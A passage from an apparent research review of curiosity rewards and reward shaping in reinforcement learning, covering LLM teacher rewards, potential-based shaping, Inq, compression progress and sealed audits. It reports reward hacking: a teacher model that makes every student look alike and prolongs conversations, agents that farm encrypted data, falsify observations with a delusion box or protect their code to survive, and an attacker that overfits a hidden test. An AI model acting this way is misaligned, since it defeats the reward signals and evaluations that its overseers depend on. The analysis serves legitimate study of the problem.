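Wan and colleagues compared three versions with a teacher trained on the external reward alone. A third language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged pairs of conversations. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two teachers did equally well.

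| Reward for each turn | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in p | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of p | 74% | 57.5% |
| p itself, minus the value for random guessing | 63% | 40.5% |

As a side effect, teachers rewarded for the level of p instead of its increase learned to prolong their conversations. If the first turn raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and it stays there, rewarding the increase gives 0.4 once, while rewarding the level gives 0.4 on every turn.

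The two versions that rewarded increases were about equally good at personalising conversations, but only the logarithmic one also beat the comparison teacher on quality. The external reward did not account for individual preferences, so some conflict between personalisation and quality is unsurprising.

### Rewards for confidence

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher when the second model became more certain of the student's preference, whether or not that model was right. This teacher did best of all with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to make every student look like the same type, which produces certainty more easily than finding out what each student prefers.

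A reward for a model's confidence in its own answers carries a similar risk. INTUITOR, a method from 2025, uses such a reward to train a model on reasoning problems without anyone checking the answers. It does nearly the opposite of Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus, because it reinforces the answers in which the model is already most confident. This can improve accuracy as long as confident answers are right more often than less confident ones. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer, training increases both its confidence in that answer and the reward it receives.

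Dai and colleagues found that the link between confidence and correctness can disappear during training. At first, their GRPO-trained model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This gap shrank as training continued and eventually vanished, a change they call calibration collapse. With the surprise bonus, the gap persisted. INTUITOR's signal would stop working if the gap vanished, but Dai and colleagues did not train a model on confidence alone, so their result does not show how soon INTUITOR would reach that point.

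*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* describes a partial safeguard by Yu and colleagues that penalises confident answers that differ from the model's majority answer. This can catch an isolated mistake, but it would reinforce a mistake the model makes most of the time.

### Exploration without a curiosity reward

An agent may also learn to explore because exploration later helps it succeed. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use this idea in LaMer, which adds no curiosity reward. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, which it can read during the next attempt along with a record of what happened. LaMer then gives each action credit for later attempts as well as its own:

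G = (reward still to come in this attempt) + 0.6 × (reward in the next attempt) + 0.36 × (reward in the one after).

The formula omits the usual discount within an attempt. In MineSweeper, a click that hits a mine gets no reward in ordinary training. In LaMer, if the agent uses what it learned from that click to win the next attempt, the click gets a credit of 0.6. A lower factor would favour immediate success, and a higher one would encourage more exploration.

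Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning, each with 24 attempts per task for each update. LaMer's success rates were higher by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 in WebShop. The LaMer agent also tried a wider variety of moves in MineSweeper than the ordinary agent, although it was not directly rewarded for variety.

This result is limited evidence against Schmidhuber's argument for building curiosity in, since a fairly small model learned to explore from external reward alone. It helped that the benefit of exploring came within two further attempts at the same task. If all three attempts fail, every action earns zero, and LaMer gives the agent no more guidance than the robot had at the locked door.

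## Adding a curiosity reward to an assigned goal

Most designers who use a curiosity reward still want the agent to finish a task, so they add the curiosity reward to the external reward for the task. The best policy for the sum may differ from the best policy for the task. When it does, a better learning algorithm makes the agent worse at the task, because it is more likely to find the policy that maximizes the sum.

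### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One path leads to an exit, where the robot receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. The other leads into a maze with no way back, where it receives a curiosity bonus of 0.2 per step for the remaining 100 steps, or 20 in total. A robot that maximizes total reward will therefore enter the maze and never reach the exit.

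If the robot can leave the maze at any time, when it should leave depends on whether it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, and with the same limit of 100 steps, it earns the most by wandering for 99 steps and leaving on the last, for a total of 29.8. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, leaving now is worth 10, while waiting one more step and then leaving is worth 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1. The same is true at every later step, so again the robot never leaves.

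Most bonuses shrink as the maze becomes familiar. The table shows the best policy at different levels of the bonus.

| Bonus per step | No way back, 100 steps | Free to leave, 100 steps, no discounting | Free to leave, no time limit, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never finish | Finish on the last step | Never finish |
| 0.05 | Finish at once | Finish on the last step | Finish at once |
| 0 | Finish at once | Finish at any time | Finish at once |

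Two of the three robots change their behaviour when the bonus falls below 0.1. The robot that is free to leave and does not discount future rewards keeps waiting as long as the bonus is above zero, because it loses nothing by waiting. A fading bonus therefore removes the distortion only if it becomes small compared with what the robot loses by waiting. Bonuses for information gain eventually fade to zero, but noise can sustain a bonus for prediction error.

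### Potential-based shaping

The same problem occurs with bonuses that have nothing to do with curiosity. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, simplifies this to a short row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Moving forward and back again earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If moving back also subtracts 3, each round trip earns −2 and the agent heads for the goal.

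Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

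Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term vanishes as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

If episodes end after a limited time, the last term does not vanish, and the agent could gain by ending in a state with a high potential. The solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues credit to Grzes in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

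*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any change that breaks the rule, except rescaling the task's reward, may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A good potential can speed up learning a lot. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of them can be enough to speed up learning. In one test by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent learned substantially faster when the potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

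Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus's usefulness depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the external rewards.

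### Why ordinary curiosity rewards do not cancel

A potential gives each state a fixed number, but a curiosity reward depends on the agent's history. Suppose a robot enters a room twice from the same doorway, earning 1 the first time and 0.5 the second. No function of just the two states, doorway and room, can produce both amounts. A round trip through unfamiliar rooms also earns a positive total, whereas potential-based bonuses without discounting add up to zero on any round trip. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that intrinsic rewards may change the optimal policy, but cites many experiments in which they helped agents learn better policies.

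Letting the potential depend on history seems an obvious fix, but by itself it achieves nothing. Let F_t be the bonus at step t and U_t the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t onwards. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1)

by definition. With Φ_t = −U_t, every bonus whatsoever has the form of a difference between potentials. The cancellation still works, but it leaves U₀, the total bonus the agent will collect, and this depends on what the agent does. At the junction, U₀ is 20 if the robot wanders and 0 if it finishes. Forbes and colleagues therefore add a condition, that whatever remains after the cancellation must not depend on the agent's current action.

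*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) instead treats what the agent has learned as part of its state, so that a potential can reward useful knowledge. With potentials of the right form, the bonus preserves the best final policies. In meta-learning, where training produces a learning algorithm instead of a single policy, it preserves the best learning algorithms. The paper converts a prediction-error bonus into this form to avoid the noisy-TV problem. The designer has to convert the bonus by hand, and the experiments used only small problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill.

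### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues offer an automatic conversion. The agent receives its curiosity reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts everything it has paid:

final bonus = −Σ F_n / γ^(N−1−n), summed over all earlier steps n,

where N is the number of steps in the episode. The division by a power of γ makes the repayment cancel the original bonus exactly once both are discounted. In the maze without discounting, a robot that collected 19.8 over 99 steps would lose 19.8 on the last, so wandering would earn it nothing overall. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on the agent's later actions. Random Network Distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module satisfy this, but most rewards for empowerment do not, because they measure what the agent could do next.

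A perfect learner would see at once that the bonus adds nothing overall, because it is later subtracted, and would ignore it. The method helps only because a real agent takes time to learn this and explores in the meantime. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard the long delay before the subtraction as an advantage. They also define a family of variants that subtract each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

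They tested these in DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The curiosity reward was α/n for the nth visit to a tile within an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. The table gives results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. "Centred" means that the program subtracted the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction would be close to zero on average.

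| Curiosity reward | Training steps before convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | – |
| Ordinary | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | – |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The ordinary bonus taught the agent to reach the goal but also to linger on the way. With these settings, delaying the goal by one step reduces its discounted reward by at most 0.005. Waiting on a new tile earns 0.0125, then 0.0083, then 0.00625, so the agent gains by spending about three extra steps there. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting earns at most 0.0025, which is usually less than the reward lost by delaying the goal. The agent with the ordinary bonus then took 37.3 steps, close to the 35.9 of an agent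 without one. Some of the versions that later take back the bonus also learned more slowly than the ordinary bonus in that easier setting, perhaps because the agent learned to disregard the bonus too soon.

If the curiosity rewards are not centred, subtracting their total at the end of an episode gives the last step a large penalty. An agent may then learn to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode.

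These methods did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, combined them with Random Network Distillation. When the program subtracted the bonus at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point, with or without centring, though each version had only one run. The amount subtracted grows exponentially with the delay. With γ = 0.99, the program must subtract about 23,000 for a bonus of 1 received a thousand steps before the end. Subtracting the bonus after a single step worked best, but over ten runs it still scored significantly lower than ordinary Random Network Distillation.

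The optimality guarantee applied in all of these failures. It covers which policy is best under the modified reward, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns that policy, so an agent may never find a key even though finding one would still be optimal.

### Reducing the weight

A simpler way to keep the curiosity reward from changing the task is to multiply it by a weight that falls to zero during training. Once the weight is zero, the agent optimises only the external reward, so the best policies are again the ones that are best for the task. The agent still needs enough training after that point to find one.

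In the 2025 experiments, the weight on the curiosity reward fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. The agent did well at first because the weight passed through values that worked better than 1, the value that the original work on Random Network Distillation used without testing others. But the agent's score dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero, and it never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that this method can either preserve the task's best policy or make good use of curiosity, but has difficulty doing both.

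In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues proposed a method that uses constrained optimisation to adjust the weight automatically, lowering it when the task doesn't require exploration and raising it when it does. At the junction, such a method should reduce the bonus below 0.1 once the agent knows about the exit. A robot stuck in an unrewarding area could also get a larger bonus again later, whereas a fixed schedule cannot respond to what the agent needs. Forbes and colleagues object that the method may change which policies are best and needs additional networks and computation.

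Any rule that relies on task performance also lacks the information it needs when every attempt scores zero, because the scores are the same whether the agent needs more curiosity or is wasting its time at a noisy television. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, as some designers do with language models, does not help when there are no correct answers.

### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

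Offsetting every curiosity bonus removes more than necessary. A bonus can harmlessly make one bad action look better than another, as long as both still look worse than a good one. ADOPS, which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes a bonus only when it would make an action that is bad under the external reward look good, or a good one look bad.

The agent keeps separate estimates of future external reward and future curiosity reward. Suppose its current policy has an expected external value of 5 and an expected curiosity value of 10, while jumping over a skull has values of 4 and 12. The jump is worse for the task, but its total of 16 exceeds the policy's 15, so ADOPS cuts the bonus for the jump by slightly more than 1. If the jump's curiosity value were 10.5, its total would be 14.5 and ADOPS would not change the bonus. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current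 policy but has a lower total, ADOPS raises the bonus to make up the difference.

Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policies. Their proof doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on the agent's future actions. The proof does assume that value estimates are accurate, and that the training algorithm won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would make it clearly better. The first assumption is more doubtful in practice, because the agent's estimates of external reward are worst before it has found any, which is also when it most needs curiosity.

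For this reason they tested a version, ADOPES, that starts without corrections and gradually strengthens them. Over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, it scored significantly higher than ordinary Random Network Distillation (p = 0.038). The other two versions also averaged higher scores than the ordinary bonus, and all three clearly outscored the falling weight. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one game, the p-value is not very small given the number of methods compared, and the ordinary bonus may have had a poorly chosen weight. A version of ADOPES that began with half the usual weight learned faster than the others.

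### Separate policies for exploring and acting

A designer can also avoid the combined reward by training one policy to explore and another to do the task, as in *Never Give Up*, Agent57 and the method of Punjwani and Goldblum. At the junction, the exploring policy could wander through the maze forever while the task policy learned from the exploring policy's records that the exit gives a reward of 10.

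The acting policy receives no bonus, so curiosity doesn't change which acting policy is best, even if the exploring policy's bonus never fades. However, the acting policy can learn only from situations that appear in the data. If the explorer avoids the exit because leaving ends its supply of novelty, the acting policy may never learn what the exit is worth. Separating the policies also doesn't restrain the explorer. A household robot can still spend its training hours opening cupboards instead of cleaning the kitchen, even if the policy it eventually uses is good.

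### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), that combines exploring with seeking external reward without adding a curiosity reward to the external reward. Its beliefs, like AIXI's, give more weight to simpler environments. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected external reward, and curiosity determines only how often it explores instead.

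That something else is a step of an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximises expected information gain. At each moment, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those that it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each step of a two-step expedition and 1/36 for each step of a three-step one.

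Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that, with probability 1, the difference between the value of its policy and the best achievable value from its current position shrinks to zero. BayesExp, the earlier agent that explores in bursts, achieves this only on average over time.

The proof relies on Inq's initial uncertainty having finite entropy. This limits the total information Inq can expect to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. But as long as some expedition would still be informative, Inq has a chance of completing it. In the long run, Inq can learn little from an expedition of any fixed length, so it can predict the results of any course of action over that many steps, including actions it rarely takes, and choose the best one. Inq's policy must be random because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal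 in all computable environments.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among those Inq considers and that the agent does not keep becoming more far-sighted. Ordinary discounting by γᵗ satisfies the second condition. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent that keeps becoming more far-sighted could have the same guarantee. They also note that no computable policy can have this guarantee for all computable environments, so a real program would have to consider a smaller set.

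The theorem also does not specify how long learning takes. Inq does not commit to an expedition, so it must choose at random to continue at every step. For a twenty-step expedition, such as trying a new combination on a twenty-move lock, the probability of choosing to continue is at most 1/8,400 per step. By this rule alone, the chance of completing the expedition from a given start is at most about 1 in 10⁷⁸. Cohen and colleagues defend the design, arguing that an agent that kept committing to long expeditions would repeatedly lose a lot of reward.

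They tested an approximation of Inq in AIXIjs, again with a single unreliable dispenser, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which picks one possible environment at random and acts as if it were the true one. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, probably because a Thompson sampling agent moves at random when the environment it picks has the dispenser beyond its planning range. Exploring a grid well mostly means visiting new squares, so these tests show little about how Inq would cope with harder environments.

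The guarantee is also relative to the best Inq can still do from its current position. It does not rule out irreversible mistakes, and enough exploration may make them likely in an environment that contains traps. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself on its first step and earns zero reward from then on. That agent is asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn more after that step.

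## Earning curiosity reward without the intended learning

An agent can collect curiosity reward without learning anything useful, even when its designer has balanced curiosity against a task. Compression progress seems well protected against this, since neither white noise nor a dark room yields it for long, but an agent could still earn it indefinitely from data that someone has deliberately made unreadable.

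### The encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented his theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he argued that science and art both distil the essence of things, as when a caricaturist captures a famous face in a few lines. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the safety of advanced AI, objected that an agent could earn much more reward by building a machine that encrypts a long, regular stream of bits, such as all 1s, and then reveals the key. The stream would look random until the key appeared, and the agent could then compress it to almost nothing.

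Yudkowsky recalled the exchange in a talk at Stanford, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016 as *AI Alignment*. He used it to illustrate how people who propose a goal for an AI think of behaviour they would like to see, such as science and art, while the agent searches a wider range of behaviour for whatever scores highest. Tests on a weak agent may not expose this problem, because the agent cannot yet find the better-scoring option. Banning that option may not help either, since the agent can move to the nearest one that the ban does not cover. If the designers banned encryption, for example, the agent could scramble the pixels of a plain picture and later reveal how it had scrambled them.

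Adding up Schmidhuber's rewards over the agent's life shows why encryption pays so well. Each reward compares two compressors on the same history, so the agent earns every reduction in cost but is never charged when a new observation makes the history longer. The total is

total reward = (sum of the costs of all observations on arrival) − (final cost of the whole history),

where an observation's cost on arrival is the number of extra bits that the compressor of that moment needs to store it. The agent therefore profits from data that is expensive when it arrives and cheap later. A familiar dark room is cheap throughout and noise is expensive throughout. An encrypted stream of 1s costs as much as noise on arrival and almost nothing once the agent has the key. Hardly any data could pay better, because a sensible compressor never spends many more bits on an observation than it would take to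 store it unprocessed.

Schmidhuber puts human sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, ten seconds of encrypted 1s followed by the key would earn the agent about a million bits of reward. The agent could learn exactly how the machine works and still be unable to predict the next key, so each new stream would earn it as much reward as the last.

### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

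Looks describes a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which the agent records a long, random-looking sequence from a pseudorandom number generator and then obtains the generator's starting value, called the seed. The agent can then replace the whole sequence with the seed and the generator's code. The two objections are closely related because many ciphers combine the data with a pseudorandom sequence whose seed is the key. If the data are all 0s, the encrypted stream is the sequence itself.

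Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the sequence has a million. An agent with the seed can store 256 bits instead of a million. Its reward is 999,744 bits minus the length of the generator's code, which is short and needs storing only once. The agent would earn as much by learning the odds of about 1,880 lamps like the one that is on nine times out of ten.

This calculation assumes that the agent cannot compress the sequence without being given the seed, but an agent with unlimited computation could. Before it learned the seed, it could write a program that stores only roughly the first 256 bits of the sequence, tries every possible seed until one reproduces them, and then generates the rest. If compressors are judged by length alone, this program does about as well as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed doesn't improve compression and the objection fails.

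The other version of Schmidhuber's cost adds the logarithm of the running time. The searching program may have to check 2²⁵⁶ seeds against 256 bits each, which takes 2²⁶⁴ steps and adds 264 bits, for a total of about 520. The program that contains the seed needs about a million steps to write out the sequence. This adds 20 bits, for a total of 276, so learning the seed earns 244 bits. For a seed of n bits and a sequence of L bits, the reward is roughly

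[n + log₂(n × 2ⁿ)] − [n + log₂ L] = n + log₂ n − log₂ L.

The reward is therefore never much larger than the seed, and it shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Looks considers a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. Both programs need at least 2ⁿ steps just to write it out, and the reward is only about log₂ n, or 8 bits for a 256-bit seed.

| Agent's computation | What counts as cost | Cost of the sequence without the seed | Cost with the seed | Reward |
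|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Length | about 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Unlimited | Length and log running time | about 520 | 276 | about 244 |
| Limited | Length | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |
| Limited | Length and log running time | 1,000,020 | 276 | 999,744 |

A real agent belongs in the last two rows. Trying every seed at a trillion per second would take about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years. The agent could write the searching program but could never finish running it to confirm that it reproduces the history. The best compressor the agent can use stores the million bits as they are. Penalizing running time makes no difference to this agent, because copying out a million bits takes about as many steps as generating them from a seed. Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents like this, which have too little computation to search for the seed.

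Looks's remedy, weighting progress by the importance of the data, would work if the designer gave such sequences a weight of zero. Refusing to reward data that the agent produced itself would also exclude experiments, since they all produce data through the agent's own actions, and the agent could get around the rule by having someone else run the cipher.

The trick also requires a compressor that can use a key. A small neural network that learns by gradual adjustment would be unlikely to learn to decrypt a stream from a single revealed key, so the objection hardly applies to the game-playing agents of the 2010s. It applies more directly to an agent that can write and run programs, as many language models can.

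### Interest as expected progress

Yudkowsky's account of the exchange does not include an answer from Schmidhuber. Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for helpful discussion but does not report one either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's 2026 work does not discuss keys or seeds, though parts of it are relevant to the objection.

*Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026), a version of that work written as an argument for a research programme, defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging further with something. By this definition, a decrypted stream is boring as soon as the agent has the key, because nothing remains to compress, but the machine that produced it is about as interesting as anything can be, because it can always produce another stream.

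Their result on stagnation describes an agent that knows nothing about where its data come from. Such an agent might stay away from the machine, since an encrypted stream yields no progress until the key arrives. But an agent that has watched the machine reveal a few keys has good reason to wait for the next one. *Position* allows for this kind of knowledge. It answers the criticism that an agent should judge data by their content instead of the course of past progress by saying that a mature agent would learn which families of data tend to reward further study. That would help the agent recognise rewarding data, including the machine's output, but it would not make the agent value that output any less.

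The closest thing to an answer is a warning in the same paper that synthetic data, unlike weather or living things, may allow some initial progress and then no more. Encrypted 1s are an extreme example of such shallow data. But the warning is about an agent that stops learning, whereas here the agent keeps earning reward after the worthwhile learning has stopped.

### The delusion box

Yudkowsky's agent receives genuine observations of a real machine. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can falsify its observations using a "delusion box" placed between it and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program d for the box. If the world sends observation o, the agent receives d(o). At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

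Ring and Orseau compare agents that all plan like AIXI, with unlimited computation, but maximise different things. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

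P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists to use it. Even an agent that expects an honest reward of 0.9 will use the box if it is 91 per cent sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent, which tries to observe a particular outcome as soon as possible, can fake the outcome. In the model, each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the real goal takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each correct forecast, so it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, in effect a dark room. It has to replace everything it sees, whereas the reward-seeking agent can falsify the reward alone.

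The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It cannot learn what lies behind the box by watching the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, and that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it can lose that reward only if something changes its code. Under simplified conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it gains nothing from survival alone and must keep exploring.

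Their case for the knowledge-seeking agent is less certain than it sounds. They argue for most of their claims instead of proving them, and this one concerns an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. They expect, but do not show, that a learning agent would behave similarly. Their agent also seeks improbable observations. In a noisy world, a similar measure led Aslanides's entropy-seeking agents to stay beside a source of random observations. The conclusion applies better to an agent that seeks information gain.

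Ring and Orseau do not examine an agent that seeks compression progress, but such an agent could use their delusion box in place of Yudkowsky's machine. A blank screen or static would give it no lasting reward, but the box could encrypt a stream of 1s with a key taken from the flicker of a camera image and display the key later. An ideal information-seeking agent would gain at most 256 bits from each stream, because the key is the only thing it does not know. An agent with limited computation and a reward for compression progress could gain a million bits.

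One proposed defence calculates the agent's reward from its model of the world instead of its observations. A robot that had programmed its box to show a clean kitchen would still represent the kitchen as dirty, so it would have no reason to fake the picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* supports this approach but acknowledges that the model must be accurate. It adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. The defence suits goals about the state of the world, but a curiosity reward depends on changes in the model itself, so there is no equivalent of the dirty kitchen for the model to represent correctly.

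### Progress on a hidden test

The encryption trick works because the agent chooses the data that determine its reward. Designers could instead choose the data themselves and keep them hidden from the agent. Mittal and Gupta (2026) work out what this would guarantee in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, a June preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people or agents aim for it.

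The designers fix a set of test data that the agent can neither see nor change and never trains on. Let θ(t) be the agent's world model after step t, and E(θ) its average loss on the test, such as the number of bits it needs per item. The reward for each step is the fall in this loss:

r(t) = E(θ(t−1)) − E(θ(t)).

The proof takes one line. Adding up the rewards over T steps gives

[E(θ(0)) − E(θ(1))] + [E(θ(1)) − E(θ(2))] + … = E(θ(0)) − E(θ(T)),

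because the intermediate losses cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. The agent's total reward equals its real improvement on the test. If the loss cannot fall below some minimum, the total reward has a limit too. For data that are partly random, the minimum is the entropy. An agent that starts with even odds can earn at most 0.53 bits per observation from a test about the lamp, and nothing from a test that consists of white noise.

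Under this rule, the agent no longer earns a reward from Yudkowsky's machine. No new data enter the test, so the agent cannot add data that are hard to predict at first and easy to predict later. Decrypting a stream earns a reward only if it somehow helps the agent predict the designers' data.

In practice the designers can measure the loss only on a sample of n test items. Suppose that, for every model the agent might reach, the sample loss differs from the true loss by at most Δ. The sample may make the first model look worse than it is by Δ, and the last model look better by Δ. So

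total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The number of steps in between makes no difference, since only the first and last models remain in the sum. If the agent can reach N different models and the loss always lies between 0 and R, a standard result gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, R was about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test items and δ = 0.05, the reward can overstate the true improvement by up to 0.94. A test with a hundred times as many items would reduce this to 0.094. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, which raises the bound on this overstatement above 900 for 512 items, even though the loss can never exceed 4.6. The guarantee is then useful only if training keeps the network within a much smaller set of models.

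Mittal and Gupta verified the core of the argument with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They did not verify the formula for N models in Lean, but it follows from a textbook inequality.

### Forgetting, chosen data and memorised answers

The reward must be negative when the agent gets worse. Suppose a model alternates between a loss of 1.0 and a loss of 1.5. Its rewards are −0.5 when it forgets and +0.5 when it relearns, so it gains nothing. If the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, the agent can earn 0.5 per cycle forever. When Mittal and Gupta ran such cycles 20 times, the rewards without penalties totaled 1.42 on average, while the model became worse by 0.07.

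A baseline that never falls, such as RetroAgent's best success rate so far, stops an agent from earning reward by relearning what it has forgotten. Ignoring the sign of learning progress, as Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi propose, would reward the agent twice per cycle, once for forgetting and once for relearning. They proposed this mainly to explain how people and animals explore, but a designer who copied it into an artificial agent would create this loophole.

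The test must also be independent of the data that the agent chooses to study. Otherwise the agent can improve on those data while getting worse at everything else. In one experiment, progress measured on the agent's own data was about 29 or 30, roughly 40 times the 0.73 or so measured on the hidden test. When the agent's data were most strongly biased, its performance on the hidden test fell slightly. Schmidhuber's reward is less vulnerable because it counts the agent's whole history and so penalises forgetting, but the agent still decides what goes into that history.

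Finally, a model may memorise the test. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 items. Its apparent improvement was 2.39, but its loss on fresh items rose by 1.50. An agent can do something similar without seeing the items. In another experiment, an attacker saw only the scores on a 200-item test and used 8,000 of them to select changes to its model. It improved on the test by 3.24 more than on fresh items, about twice the allowance of 1.64 the researchers had calculated, and the gap exceeded the allowance in all 20 runs. The theorem still holds, but Δ must cover every model the attacker can reach, which makes it larger.

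The attack succeeded in every run when the test had 800 items or fewer and in none when it had 3,200 or more. With 200 items, scoring each query on a new random part of the test reduced the gap to 1.37, just inside the allowance. The gap fell to zero when the attacker received rounded scores, only a single score, or a new score only after a clear improvement. These remedies also make the reward less useful for training. A single score cannot guide an agent step by step, and reporting only improvements hides the losses that the agent is supposed to be penalized for.

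### Results on grid puzzles

In their main experiment, Mittal and Gupta examined whether a hidden test helps a learner choose what to study. They trained the learner on small coloured-grid puzzles from 32 generators. In 24 of these, a rule turned one grid into another, and the other 8 produced random grids. For each of 5,000 training steps, a scheduler picked the generator using a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown rewards. They used the same algorithm for every curiosity reward. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and accuracy is the share of the relevant grid cells that the model predicted correctly on the hidden test.

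| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy | Training spent on random grids |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the hidden test | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Random Network Distillation | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| At random, with no curiosity reward | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Only learnable puzzles | 39.1% | 0% |

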